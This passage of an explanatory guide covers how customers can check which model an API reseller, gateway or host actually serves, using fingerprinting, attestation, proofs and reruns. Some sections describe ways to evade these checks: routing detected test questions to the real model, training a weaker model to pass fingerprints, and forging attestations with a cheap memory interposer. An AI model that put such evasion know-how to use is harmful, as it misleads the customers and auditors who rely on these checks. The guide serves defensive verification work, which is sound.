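Here p is the share of reference answers that gave a given word, r is the reseller's share, and m is the average of the two. The sum covers every word that either side used. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sides have no answers in common. If "heads" makes up 90% of the reference answers and 50% of the reseller's, the divergence is 0.15. The tester averages the divergence over all the questions and rejects the reseller's claim if the average exceeds a set threshold.

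Bruckner tried this on 165 models on OpenRouter, for a total of $34.44. Two batches of answers typically differed by 0.14 when they came from the same model and by 0.46 when they came from different models. At the threshold where both kinds of mistake were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted the same share of false ones. This error rate required about 600 one-word answers, and it rose to 9.5% with 240 answers and 10.6% with 120.

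An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify an accusation. Suppose one endpoint in 20 serves the wrong model. A failed test multiplies the odds of a swap by about 13 (0.927 ÷ 0.073), which raises the probability from 5% to 40%. Most of the endpoints that failed would therefore be serving the right model.

Real audits are probably less accurate, because the 7.3% comes from comparing a model with itself on the same mix of hosts. When Bruckner compared hosts with each other, the chance that a wrong model would look further from the reference than the right one fell from 97% to 88%. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose reasoning can't be turned off, including some of the most capable closed models. Customers can best use the test as a cheap first check to decide which endpoints to examine more closely.

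### An audit of shadow APIs

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap to investigate shadow APIs. These services resell closed models through their own accounts, don't document where they send requests, and let customers get around developers' regional restrictions. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA security research centre in Germany, found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

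Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three popular services, which it calls A, E and H. The official APIs served as the reference. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed because LLMmap matched them to a different model.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | A, E |
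| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek V3 release | A |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason | A, H |

In a controlled trial on endpoints running known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. At that false-alarm rate, LLMmap would wrongly flag about one of 24 honest endpoints, so chance can't explain 11 failures. But the trial covered only three kinds of swap, and LLMmap may make more mistakes on real services with hidden prompts and unusual settings.

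Four of the 11 failures are weaker evidence of cheating than the rest, because LLMmap matched the endpoint to a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A service that wanted to save money would have little reason to substitute such a model, so LLMmap may have mistaken the advertised model for a closely related one.

The two GPT-5 endpoints were probably not running GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model. Their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, far better than expected from a model of that size. They also matched GLM-4's fingerprint only loosely, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own. Model Equality Testing, which compares many answers from two sources, also showed that both endpoints' answers differed from the official API's. However, the endpoints could have been running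 a model missing from the database or GPT-5 with different settings.

The case against service H's GPT-4o mini is stronger. Its answers matched Qwen2.5 7B more closely than the official GPT-4o mini matched its own fingerprint, and its mathematics score was much lower than the official model's. The service charged 9% more than OpenAI for it. A customer who tested only graduate-level science questions would have missed the difference between the two models. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 42.9% on those questions, close to the official GPT-4o mini's 44.6%, but 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4%.

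An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint check and still perform badly. All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints passed, but each scored about 37% on MedQA, a set of US medical-licensing questions, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. One question was about a woman in labour who was bleeding heavily and asked to move to another hospital. Google's API answered it correctly in all three attempts, while the three services gave the same wrong answer every time.

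Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the three services may have limited the model's reasoning to save money. However, all three agreed with the official API on almost the same share of questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. A shared supplier, or one setting that all three handled badly, seems a better explanation than three separate decisions to cut costs by the same amount.

The study tested only three services in depth, so it can't show what share of all resellers cheat. A fingerprint match doesn't prove which model was running, or that anyone meant to deceive customers. More expensive endpoints in the study were no more accurate than cheaper ones, but 24 endpoints are too few to show that price is unrelated to accuracy.

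The team recommends using the official API where possible. For anyone who can't, it proposes four checks:

1. Send at least 24 LLMmap questions. Reject the endpoint if the closest match is the wrong model, or if its distance is more than 1.25 times the official API's.
2. Run Model Equality Testing against the official API.
3. Run a private benchmark in at least three sessions, and reject the endpoint if accuracy or speed varies too much.
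4. Look for a registered company, terms of service and a privacy policy.

It makes sense to look up the company first, which takes a few minutes and would have ruled out most of the 17 services. Because a reseller can change its supplier at any time, the team advises repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests.

### Commercial gateways

A gateway is a reseller that offers many companies' models through one API. Lin and colleagues tested ten gateways with 55 questions, asking each gateway every question five times. They trained a classifier for each model on features such as the number of reasoning steps, the length of the answer and whether the answer was correct. They withheld the gateways' names, and the numbers below are labels for six of them.

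| Source | Answers classified as GPT-4o | Answers classified as GPT-5 | Overcharge for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | 98% | 97% | None |
| Gateway 1 | 93% | 97% | None |
| Gateway 2 | 90% | 92% | 62.8% |
| Gateway 3 | 88% | 71% | 7.6% |
| Gateway 4 | 62% | 48% | None |
| Gateway 5 | 86% | 35% | None |
| Gateway 6 | 47% | 13% | None |

Gateway 6 could have scored 13% without sending the other 87% of requests to a cheaper model. If it shortened prompts or changed the settings, the classifier might no longer recognize GPT-5's own answers. But the gap from the official API is so large that a customer should stop using the gateway until its operator explains what it is doing.

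A correct bill is not evidence that a gateway is providing the right model. Gateway 6 charged exactly what its published prices implied, while gateway 2, whose answers mostly matched, charged 62.8% more than its own published prices implied. The customer could have found this overcharge with simple arithmetic.

Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which the user stated a preference early and later changed it. At turn 24, GPT-4o remembered correctly in all five runs through the official API but in only one of five through gateway 4. The gateway may have used a weaker model, or it may have silently dropped the oldest messages to save money. Someone who asked only single questions would not have noticed either change.

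A reseller's own measurements look much more reassuring. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports tests of 171 endpoints over 14 days in April. Ten showed at least one sign of substitution, and only two of the 149 with enough data did so repeatedly. BazaarLink benefits if buyers think cheating is rare among resellers, but it also publishes a tool for detecting swaps, which would seem more useful if cheating were common. It made 625 test runs, fewer than four per endpoint, so it could easily have missed occasional swaps. These studies used different services and methods, and none gives a reliable substitution rate for the whole market.

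### When only some requests go to another model

A reseller might send nine in ten requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. A test that averages all the answers could miss the substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that tests for this by requesting random numbers or strings. The method also calculates in advance how many requests the tester needs.

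Suppose the reseller swaps a share e of requests, and the test recognises a swapped answer with probability q. Each request then exposes the swap with probability e × q. The chance that n requests all miss it is (1 − eq)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−neq) when eq is small. To reduce that chance to d, the tester needs about

n = ln(1/d) / (e × q)

requests. If the reseller swaps 10% of requests and the test recognises half of the swapped answers, reducing the chance of missing the swap to 5% takes 3.0 / (0.1 × 0.5), or about 60 requests.

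This assumes that a genuine answer never looks like a swapped one. If genuine answers look suspicious 5% of the time, an honest reseller will produce about three suspicious answers in 60, so finding one doesn't show that the reseller is swapping models. The tester has to compare the number of suspicious answers with the number an honest service would produce, which takes many more requests. The table gives approximate numbers for a test that recognises half the swapped answers, misses a dishonest reseller 5% of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 5% of the time.

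| Genuine answers that look suspicious | Requests needed if 10% are swapped | Requests needed if 5% are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 120 |
| 1% | 130 | 380 |
| 5% | 360 | 1,200 |

In the case that needs 360 requests, an honest reseller would produce 18 suspicious answers on average, and one that swaps the model on 10% of requests would produce about 34. The tester should flag the service if it gets 26 or more. Halving the swapped share to 5% would more than triple the number of requests needed, so a reseller that cheats rarely is much harder to catch, although it also saves less money.

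The tester can use the same count to estimate what share of requests the reseller swaps. If a share f of all the answers look suspicious, and genuine answers look suspicious at rate a and the substitute's answers at rate q, the swapped share is about (f − a)/(q − a). With 34 suspicious answers out of 360, the estimate is 10%. If the tester doesn't know which model the reseller substitutes, q is unknown, but it can't be more than 1, so the estimate is at least 5%.

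In tests with 17 models from OpenRouter, IRIS detected a 30% swap 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that earlier trials had shown to be different enough. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to quantization and software differences. The number of requests in the table may therefore be too low for real services, where an honest host's settings can make many genuine answers look odd.

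*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for those settings. It first adjusts for changes that affect all of a host's answers, such as a different temperature, then counts individual answers that still look wrong. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. One of the substitutes was the previous release of a Qwen model. With 400 requests under ordinary user settings, API-TAIL caught a 10% swap to that model 93% of the time when an outside provider ran it, but almost never when it ran on the developer's own platform. API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-5 or Claude.

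### What a determined cheat could still hide

Cai and colleagues tested Model Equality Testing on a service that sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit copy of the model and the rest to the original. The test flagged this service about as often as it would flag an honest one. A reseller can also look for familiar test questions and send only those to the real model. In a later version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only checks "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend hardware attestation.

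Everyday questions make a test harder for a reseller to spot. Bruckner's questions can take almost any form, so a tester can reword them and mix them with normal requests. Bruckner argues that a reseller able to reproduce a model's answers to any simple question would practically be running that model. But a reseller only has to imitate the behaviour that the test measures. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model, after extra training, passed fingerprint checks meant for another model. Such a model could match exactly how the original chooses random numbers but still misread a contract.

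"Fundamentally unreliable" seems too strong a description of fingerprint tests in ordinary cases. Service H's GPT-4o mini failed a simple one, and a reseller that makes no effort to hide a large swap will probably fail one too. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, especially if the reseller knows how customers test. Adding a private test of the customer's own work makes imitation harder, because the substitute then has to do that work well. If it can, the customer loses less from the swap.

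### When the developer is also the vendor

All these checks of closed models use the developer's own API as the reference, so a customer who buys directly from OpenAI has nothing independent to compare that API with. Nobody else can run a trusted copy of GPT-5 to record how it should answer, because only OpenAI and its chosen partners have the weights. Researchers who fingerprint the official API record what OpenAI serves that day, which may not be the model it described at launch.

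Even with a partner's API, customers can't be sure which model they are getting. Bruckner found a distance of 0.39 between GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure cloud. That is much closer to the typical distance between different models than to the distance between two batches from the same model. The two companies may have been serving different releases or using different settings. The test can't show which company, if either, was serving the original GPT-4.

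Customers can fingerprint the official API on the day they start using it and repeat the test every month. A sudden change would be a good reason to ask the developer what happened. But the test wouldn't show that the first model was the advertised one, so a developer that served a cheaper model from the start would pass every month.

### Products built on an undisclosed model

A company can also sell a model under its own name without saying that it is based on someone else's. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched Composer 2 as its own model. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer known as Fynn intercepted the tool's outgoing requests and found a model identifier in plain text. Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

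Cursor confirmed this. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger, who called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss". A Cursor employee said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor did the rest. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this work as "continued pretraining" followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. Buyers can look for the word "continued", which means that the company started with an existing model.

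eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Moonshot confirmed Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Customers who ordered Composer 2 also received it. But a customer with a policy against Chinese models could have broken that policy without knowing it. Using Kimi's weights doesn't by itself send anyone's code to China, because the weights run on the host's machines, wherever those are.

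Fynn's method works only when the software on the customer's computer sends the model's name. The office manager's contract app probably calls the model from the app maker's server, where she can't see the request. Fingerprinting might help. Bruckner found a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model, which is as close as two batches of answers from a single model. This is strong evidence of a link between them, but it doesn't show whether Writer trained the Qwen model further or the endpoint was serving something other than Palmyra.

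Failing to find a match is weaker evidence than finding one, because further training can erase the original model's response patterns. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models is a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. A buyer who cares about a model's origin should therefore ask the vendor in writing which base model it uses, under what licence, and which company hosts it.

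The base model behind a service may change. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But in November 2026, a US congressional report said that Cursor planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). A company that relies on Composer should ask Cursor for notice before the base model changes, and rerun its private tests when it does.

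## Hardware and cryptographic proof of what was run

Testing a service from outside cannot show whether it will run the same model tomorrow or who reads the questions users send. A few services run the model in a secure enclave, which the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The hardware then provides evidence of what code is running there by signing a statement called an attestation. Cai and colleagues recommend this approach but note that it depends on hosts choosing to adopt it.

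### How attestation works

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash. Suppose the maker of the office manager's contract app sends text to a host that offers attestation:

1. The host publishes the software it intends to run, along with its hash, which engineers call a measurement.
2. The enclave starts, and the hardware measures the code it has loaded.
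3. The software in the enclave creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. The app sends a random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the measurement and the public key. The random number stops the host from reusing an old statement.
5. The app checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement matches the published value. Only then does it encrypt the contract and send it.

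If the host adds a line of code that saves prompts, the measurement changes and the app refuses to send anything.

Attestation identifies the model only if the measurement covers the weights. If the measured software loads whatever file is in a folder, the attestation looks the same whether that file holds Llama 3.1 70B or the 8B version. The software therefore has to check the weights against a hash written into its own code. For an open-weight model, a customer can hash the public download and compare the result with that hash. This would expose even the 8-bit copies that tests of a host's answers often miss.

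The hash of a closed model identifies a file that outsiders have never seen, but it can still show that the vendor is serving the same file as last month, or the one an auditor tested.

### Whom the user still has to trust

| Who | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chip maker | A design flaw or a stolen key lets someone sign false statements |
| Anyone who can touch the machine | They attack the hardware directly |
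| Whoever reviewed the code | The published code contains a mistake or a deliberate leak |
| The maker of the user's own software | The app skips the check, or saves the text before encrypting it |

The last row matters most to the office manager. The host's attestation can convince the app's maker that the host isn't storing her contract. But the maker could still store it, because the maker's server reads the text before encrypting it for the enclave.

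### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute runs Apple's AI features when a request is too large for the customer's device. Apple promises that its servers process each request in memory and keep no user data afterwards. Before an iPhone sends a request, it automatically checks the server's attestation against a public log of the software Apple has released.

Apple writes the server software, the software on the phone that checks it, and the rules for what the phone accepts. Without outside inspection, users would therefore have only Apple's word that the system works as claimed. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* describes how Apple published source code for both sides of the check and offered rewards to people who found flaws.

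This inspection has found at least one serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used Apple's public tools to find a bug in the software that sets up each server, and earned $150,000 for it. An attacker who exploited the bug could write files with full privileges and redirect data about requests to an outside machine. In the published source, a function that should have checked part of the set-up was empty. Attestation can't catch a mistake like this, because a server running the flawed code was running exactly what Apple had published. But the researcher could find the bug only because Apple let outsiders examine the system.

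In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two extra safeguards. Apple keeps a public record of every Google machine in the system, and nobody can edit that record without being detected. It also requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers for any part that could leak user data if compromised. Apple retains control of the software and promises to publish all of it for inspection. It also wrote that the service would reach its full protections gradually over a summer preview, so early users may have had less protection than the announcement described.

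Apple has also had an ordinary audit of its controls over how it sets up these servers. The public report, *SOC 3* (2026), includes an examination by Ernst & Young and covers a period that ended on 30 April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres.

### Confidential GPUs

Other companies can build similar services from parts they rent. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA shipped a GPU with confidential computing, its version of an enclave, in 2023. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the first confidential version of the TPU, Google's own AI chip.

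The partners in the double-blind Gemini test say the protection adds less than 5% computing overhead, but a host that spreads a large model over many chips should measure the overhead for itself.

A host can also rent confidential GPUs without giving customers any way to check them. The hardware may then protect the host from its cloud company, but customers still have to trust the host's claims about what it runs.

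### Breaking an enclave for under $1,000

Enclaves encrypt what they store in the computer's memory. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published an attack on the current generation of enclaves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. The researchers built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

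The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone who watches long enough can learn which encrypted pattern stands for which value. The researchers used this to recover the secret key that signs an Intel machine's attestations, even though Intel's system rated the machine fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from software in an enclave on AMD's Zen 5 server chips.

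An attacker needs physical access to a machine and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes. A host could attack its own machines this way, but a customer or remote hacker couldn't.

Guarding one data centre doesn't solve the problem either, because a stolen key can sign false statements for a different computer. An attacker could buy one genuine machine, extract its key and use it to pass off an unprotected server as an enclave. Chuang and colleagues ran an unprotected chat service that still passed NVIDIA's attestation check. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's GPUs were vulnerable because their attestation depends on a protected virtual machine running on an Intel or AMD processor.

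Two earlier attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used a device on the memory connection, but they worked only on an older type of memory. In response to these attacks, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its promised protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

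The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and mainly fears hackers, but it is little help to one who wants protection from the host itself, which some companies sell enclaves as providing. That customer needs evidence of where the machine is and who controls it. Some services have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only listed processors. Apple's record of Google machines should help in the same way, since a forged statement from an unlisted computer would fail the check.

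Some attacks need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's enclaves, and a flaw Google found in early 2025 in how AMD processors checked their own updates. A customer's software should therefore also reject machines without the latest security updates.

### Certified weights behind an uncertified filter

Even a perfect attestation covers only what someone chose to measure. A request usually passes through a router, a hidden system prompt and perhaps a safety filter, and any of these can determine the answer.

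In June 2026 a tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's own API and through OpenRouter. Eleven models graded the answers, and their median ratings were 57% harmful for OpenRouter and 12% for Google. The tester later compared two of OpenRouter's routes to the model. Both reported the same dated version, but one complied with about a quarter of the requests and the other with a few percent.

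The cause could have been different weights, a hidden instruction or different settings. If it was a hidden instruction, a certificate for the weights would have been correct on both routes and would not have revealed the difference. This was one model and one reseller, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But someone who relies on a model's safety test needs a signed statement that covers the system prompt, the filter and the route as well as the weights. The same hardware could sign hashes of those too.

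### Proof by mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host sends a proof that those weights produced it from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

Random checks let a customer verify a calculation without repeating it. Suppose a host says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The customer can choose a random list of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. Proof systems extend the idea to a whole model and add steps that hide the numbers.

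Checking a cryptographic proof takes the customer little computation, but producing one takes the host a great deal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion. If each token needs its own pass, the second system would take about four and a half hours to prove a 20-token reply and more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

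Those figures come from systems published in 2024 and 2025, and the 18-day figure may be too high. A computer can run a finished text through a model in one pass, so a proof may not have to repeat the work for every token. Even so, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) puts the overhead of such proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation. An answer that costs one cent to compute would cost $10 to $100 to prove. That could make sense for a rare, high-value decision but not for everyday questions. The proofs also don't hide the prompt from the host.

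### Running the answer again

For an open-weight model, a check that needs fewer resources is to regenerate some of the host's answers on a trusted copy. But the answers can differ even when the host is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. With three-digit arithmetic, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with the most probable token chosen every time, produced 80 different answers.

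DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", allows for this noise. It uses the way most serving software picks tokens at random. The software gives each possible token i a total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓ is the model's raw score, T is the temperature and g is a random number. It picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so two computers with the same seed draw the same ones and should nearly always pick the same token.

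Suppose the trusted copy gives "thirty" a total of 5.23, "ninety" 5.20 and "sixty" 1.20. If the host returned "thirty", the difference from the highest total is zero. If it returned "ninety", the difference is 0.03, which rounding could explain. If it returned "sixty", the difference is 4.03, which would be much harder to explain. The tester averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with what machines produce when they run the model as claimed.

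In trials on three small models, Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. With 300 tokens, a 4-bit copy scored worse than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. They also report detecting 8-bit copies within a few thousand tokens, which Zhu and colleagues' rank test could not do reliably.

A customer who sends a seed with every request can decide afterwards which answers to recheck. The host then can't save the real model for test questions, because any question might become one. If the host cheats on 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

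This requires the host to accept a seed and disclose exactly how it picks tokens. Without that help, the tester can set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from token selection, but a dishonest host could use the real model only for requests at that setting. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested DiFR with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

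The tester also has to decide which differences to accept. For one of the three models, switching between two legitimate serving programs made about as much difference as storing its working memory at 8 bits.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran the temperature-zero version of the check on five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, sending each 2,000 prompts. Groq's results were close to full precision, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, though an older prompt template probably explains much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra. Each host produced about 500,000 tokens, so at a few dollars per million tokens the check would cost a dollar or two per host.

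In a version for hosts willing to change their software, the host sends a compressed sample of the model's internal numbers with each answer. This version needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy of the model. This confirms that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a host could write an answer some other way, run the real model over it and send the resulting numbers.

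### Committing before the questions

Some checks ask for internal numbers only after the host has answered. A dishonest host can then serve everyone from a cheap model and run the real one only when a tester asks. In April 2026 Liu proposed making the host commit itself first:

1. While the model answers, the host uses a sparse autoencoder, a program that translates the model's internal numbers into a list of recognisable features. It keeps the 32 strongest for each token.
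2. The host hashes each list, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one 32-byte code remains. It sends this code with the answer.
3. The tester picks a few tokens at random and asks for their lists. If the host changes a list now, it will no longer match the code.
4. The tester compares the lists with published reference values for the real model and rejects the answer if they are too far apart.

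Liu tried 17 ways of cheating, using models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. The method caught all of them, and the most successful cheat scored 2.78 times the rejection threshold. The smallest model's threshold was the highest score from 112 honest runs, so none of those runs crossed it. The extra work added at most 2.1% to the host's computing time when it handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled one at a time.

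A host could still answer with a cheap model and then run the real one over the text to produce the right lists. Liu measured this as costing 97% as much as honest service, which would leave almost no reason to cheat. But Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text, so a well-organised cheat might save more than Liu's figure suggests. Liu has not tested the method on models with 70 billion weights or more, where a swap would save the most money. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder for each model.

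| Method | What the vendor must do | What the checker needs | Extra cost | Hides the prompt from the host? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Run measured code on special hardware | Published measurements and software to compare them | Under 5% in the Gemini test | Yes, if the code and hardware are sound |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Commit to the weights and prove every answer | The commitment and a program that checks proofs | 1,000 to 10,000 times the computing | No |
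| Rerunning answers | Accept a seed and disclose how it picks tokens | The weights and a trusted machine | None for the vendor; the checker reruns a sample | No |
| Committed traces | Record features and send a code with each answer | Reference values for that model | Up to 2.1% in large batches | No |

Only attestation offers any privacy from the host. A customer who mainly wants to know whether a host runs the right open-weight model can check today by rerunning answers, without depending on a chip maker. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, but its developer could use the same method to check the partners that host it.

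### Telling a checkable attestation from a marketing claim

Phrases such as "encrypted in transit and at rest" and "runs on confidential GPUs" describe security measures that customers can't check. "Encrypted in transit and at rest" doesn't even cover the moment when the model reads the text, since an ordinary server has to decrypt it first. A vendor with real attestation should be able to answer five questions:

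1. What checks the attestation, and does it refuse to send data if the check fails? A certificate on a web page protects nobody if the app sends the text anyway.
2. Where are the published measurements, and can outsiders inspect the code behind them? Without the code, a matching measurement shows only that the vendor is running what it meant to run.
3. Does the measurement cover the weights, the system prompt, the filter and the router? The vendor should list anything it leaves out.
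4. How does the check establish where the machine is and who controls it? Since TEE.fail, the chip maker's signature alone is not enough if the customer distrusts the host.
5. Who outside the company has reviewed the code, and when? The review should cover the current version.

The office manager doesn't have to understand the answers in detail. She can ask the vendor for the instructions an outsider would follow to run the check, and give them to someone technical. If the vendor has no such instructions, she should treat its claim as an ordinary promise. She should also ask where the encryption begins. The app's maker can read her contract on the way if encryption begins on the maker's server, but not if it begins on her own computer and ends inside the enclave.

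## Running an open-weight model yourself

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machine doesn't have to ask a host which model is answering or how long it keeps prompts. It still has to trust the developer about how it made the model. The five kinds of claim change in different ways:

| Kind of claim | What changes on one's own machine | What the user still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
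| Identity | The user can check that the files match the developer's | What the developer trained the model on |
| Quality | The user chooses the precision, settings and software | The developer's published scores, until someone reruns them |
| Safety | The model stays the same until the user changes it | That the weights contain no hidden behaviour |
| Data handling | Text stays on the machine if the network is closed | The software that runs the model |
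| Billing | There is no charge per token | Nothing, though hardware and electricity cost money |

Claims about training data are especially hard to check. In a joint advisory, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) allege that six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that some of them used the text to train their own. The weights of Alibaba's Qwen models are public, but they contain no list of training documents, so downloading them doesn't show whether Alibaba trained them on text from American models.

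### Installing the model safely

A careful installation has five steps:

1. **Find the developer's own repository.** Most developers publish weights on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can upload a model. Follow the link from the developer's website, because a stranger can choose a similar account name. Write down the exact revision, since the developer may change the files later.

2. **Compare the hashes.** Calculate a hash of every downloaded file and compare it with the published one. Even if they match, someone who took over the developer's account could have replaced both the file and its hash. A digital signature protects against this if the developer keeps the signing key elsewhere and the user gets the matching public key from another source. Many models have no signature. A hash that someone else recorded on release day is a weaker substitute.

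3. **Use a format that can't run code.** Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that an attacker can hide malware in a model file, so that simply loading the model runs it. Older PyTorch files often use Python's pickle format, which allows this. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a short description of them. Some models also need extra Python code from the repository, and someone should read that code before allowing it to run.

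4. **Close the network.** Download everything first, then block outgoing connections and let only the office's own computers reach the machine. Weights can't send data anywhere by themselves, but the software that runs them can. Updates need the same care as the first installation, as the malware in LiteLLM's software showed. If the model can send email or browse the web, it has a way around the block.

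5. **Rerun some of the developer's published tests.** A much lower score usually means that something is wrong with the installation.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, followed much of this procedure for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks. It also used a prompt from Z.ai specifying how to format answers to mathematics problems. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so a user who left it out might have wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

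Rerunning a test can't rule out small faults. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 science questions, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points. An installation that had lost 2 points would probably look fine.

### When genuine weights look faulty

Most of a vLLM engineer's tool calls with Kimi K2 failed, mainly because of how vLLM applied the chat template, a small file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Checking the hashes of the weights would not have helped, because the weights were genuine.

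The engineer found this by applying the template separately and sending the finished text to a more basic vLLM endpoint, which continues whatever text it receives. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights could not have been causing them. Anyone with a similar problem can start by printing the exact text that reaches the model and comparing it with the developer's example.

Moonshot fixed the template by changing a small configuration file in the model's repository. Someone who downloaded the model before the fix would have the same weights but the old template, so it is worth checking the hashes of the small files too, and looking for later corrections.

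Another cause was that the download doesn't include a step that Moonshot's API performs, which is to rename the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them. If a conversation from another system uses different labels, Kimi may copy their style, and vLLM rejected calls labeled that way. Users who move old conversations to their own installation have to rename the labels themselves.

After the fixes, the installation matched the official API on when to call a tool about as often as repeated runs of the API match each other. But about a quarter of the tool calls still had errors, even though vLLM completed 3,997 of the 4,000 requests. Completed requests are therefore weak evidence that the model is working properly.

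### The effect of lower precision

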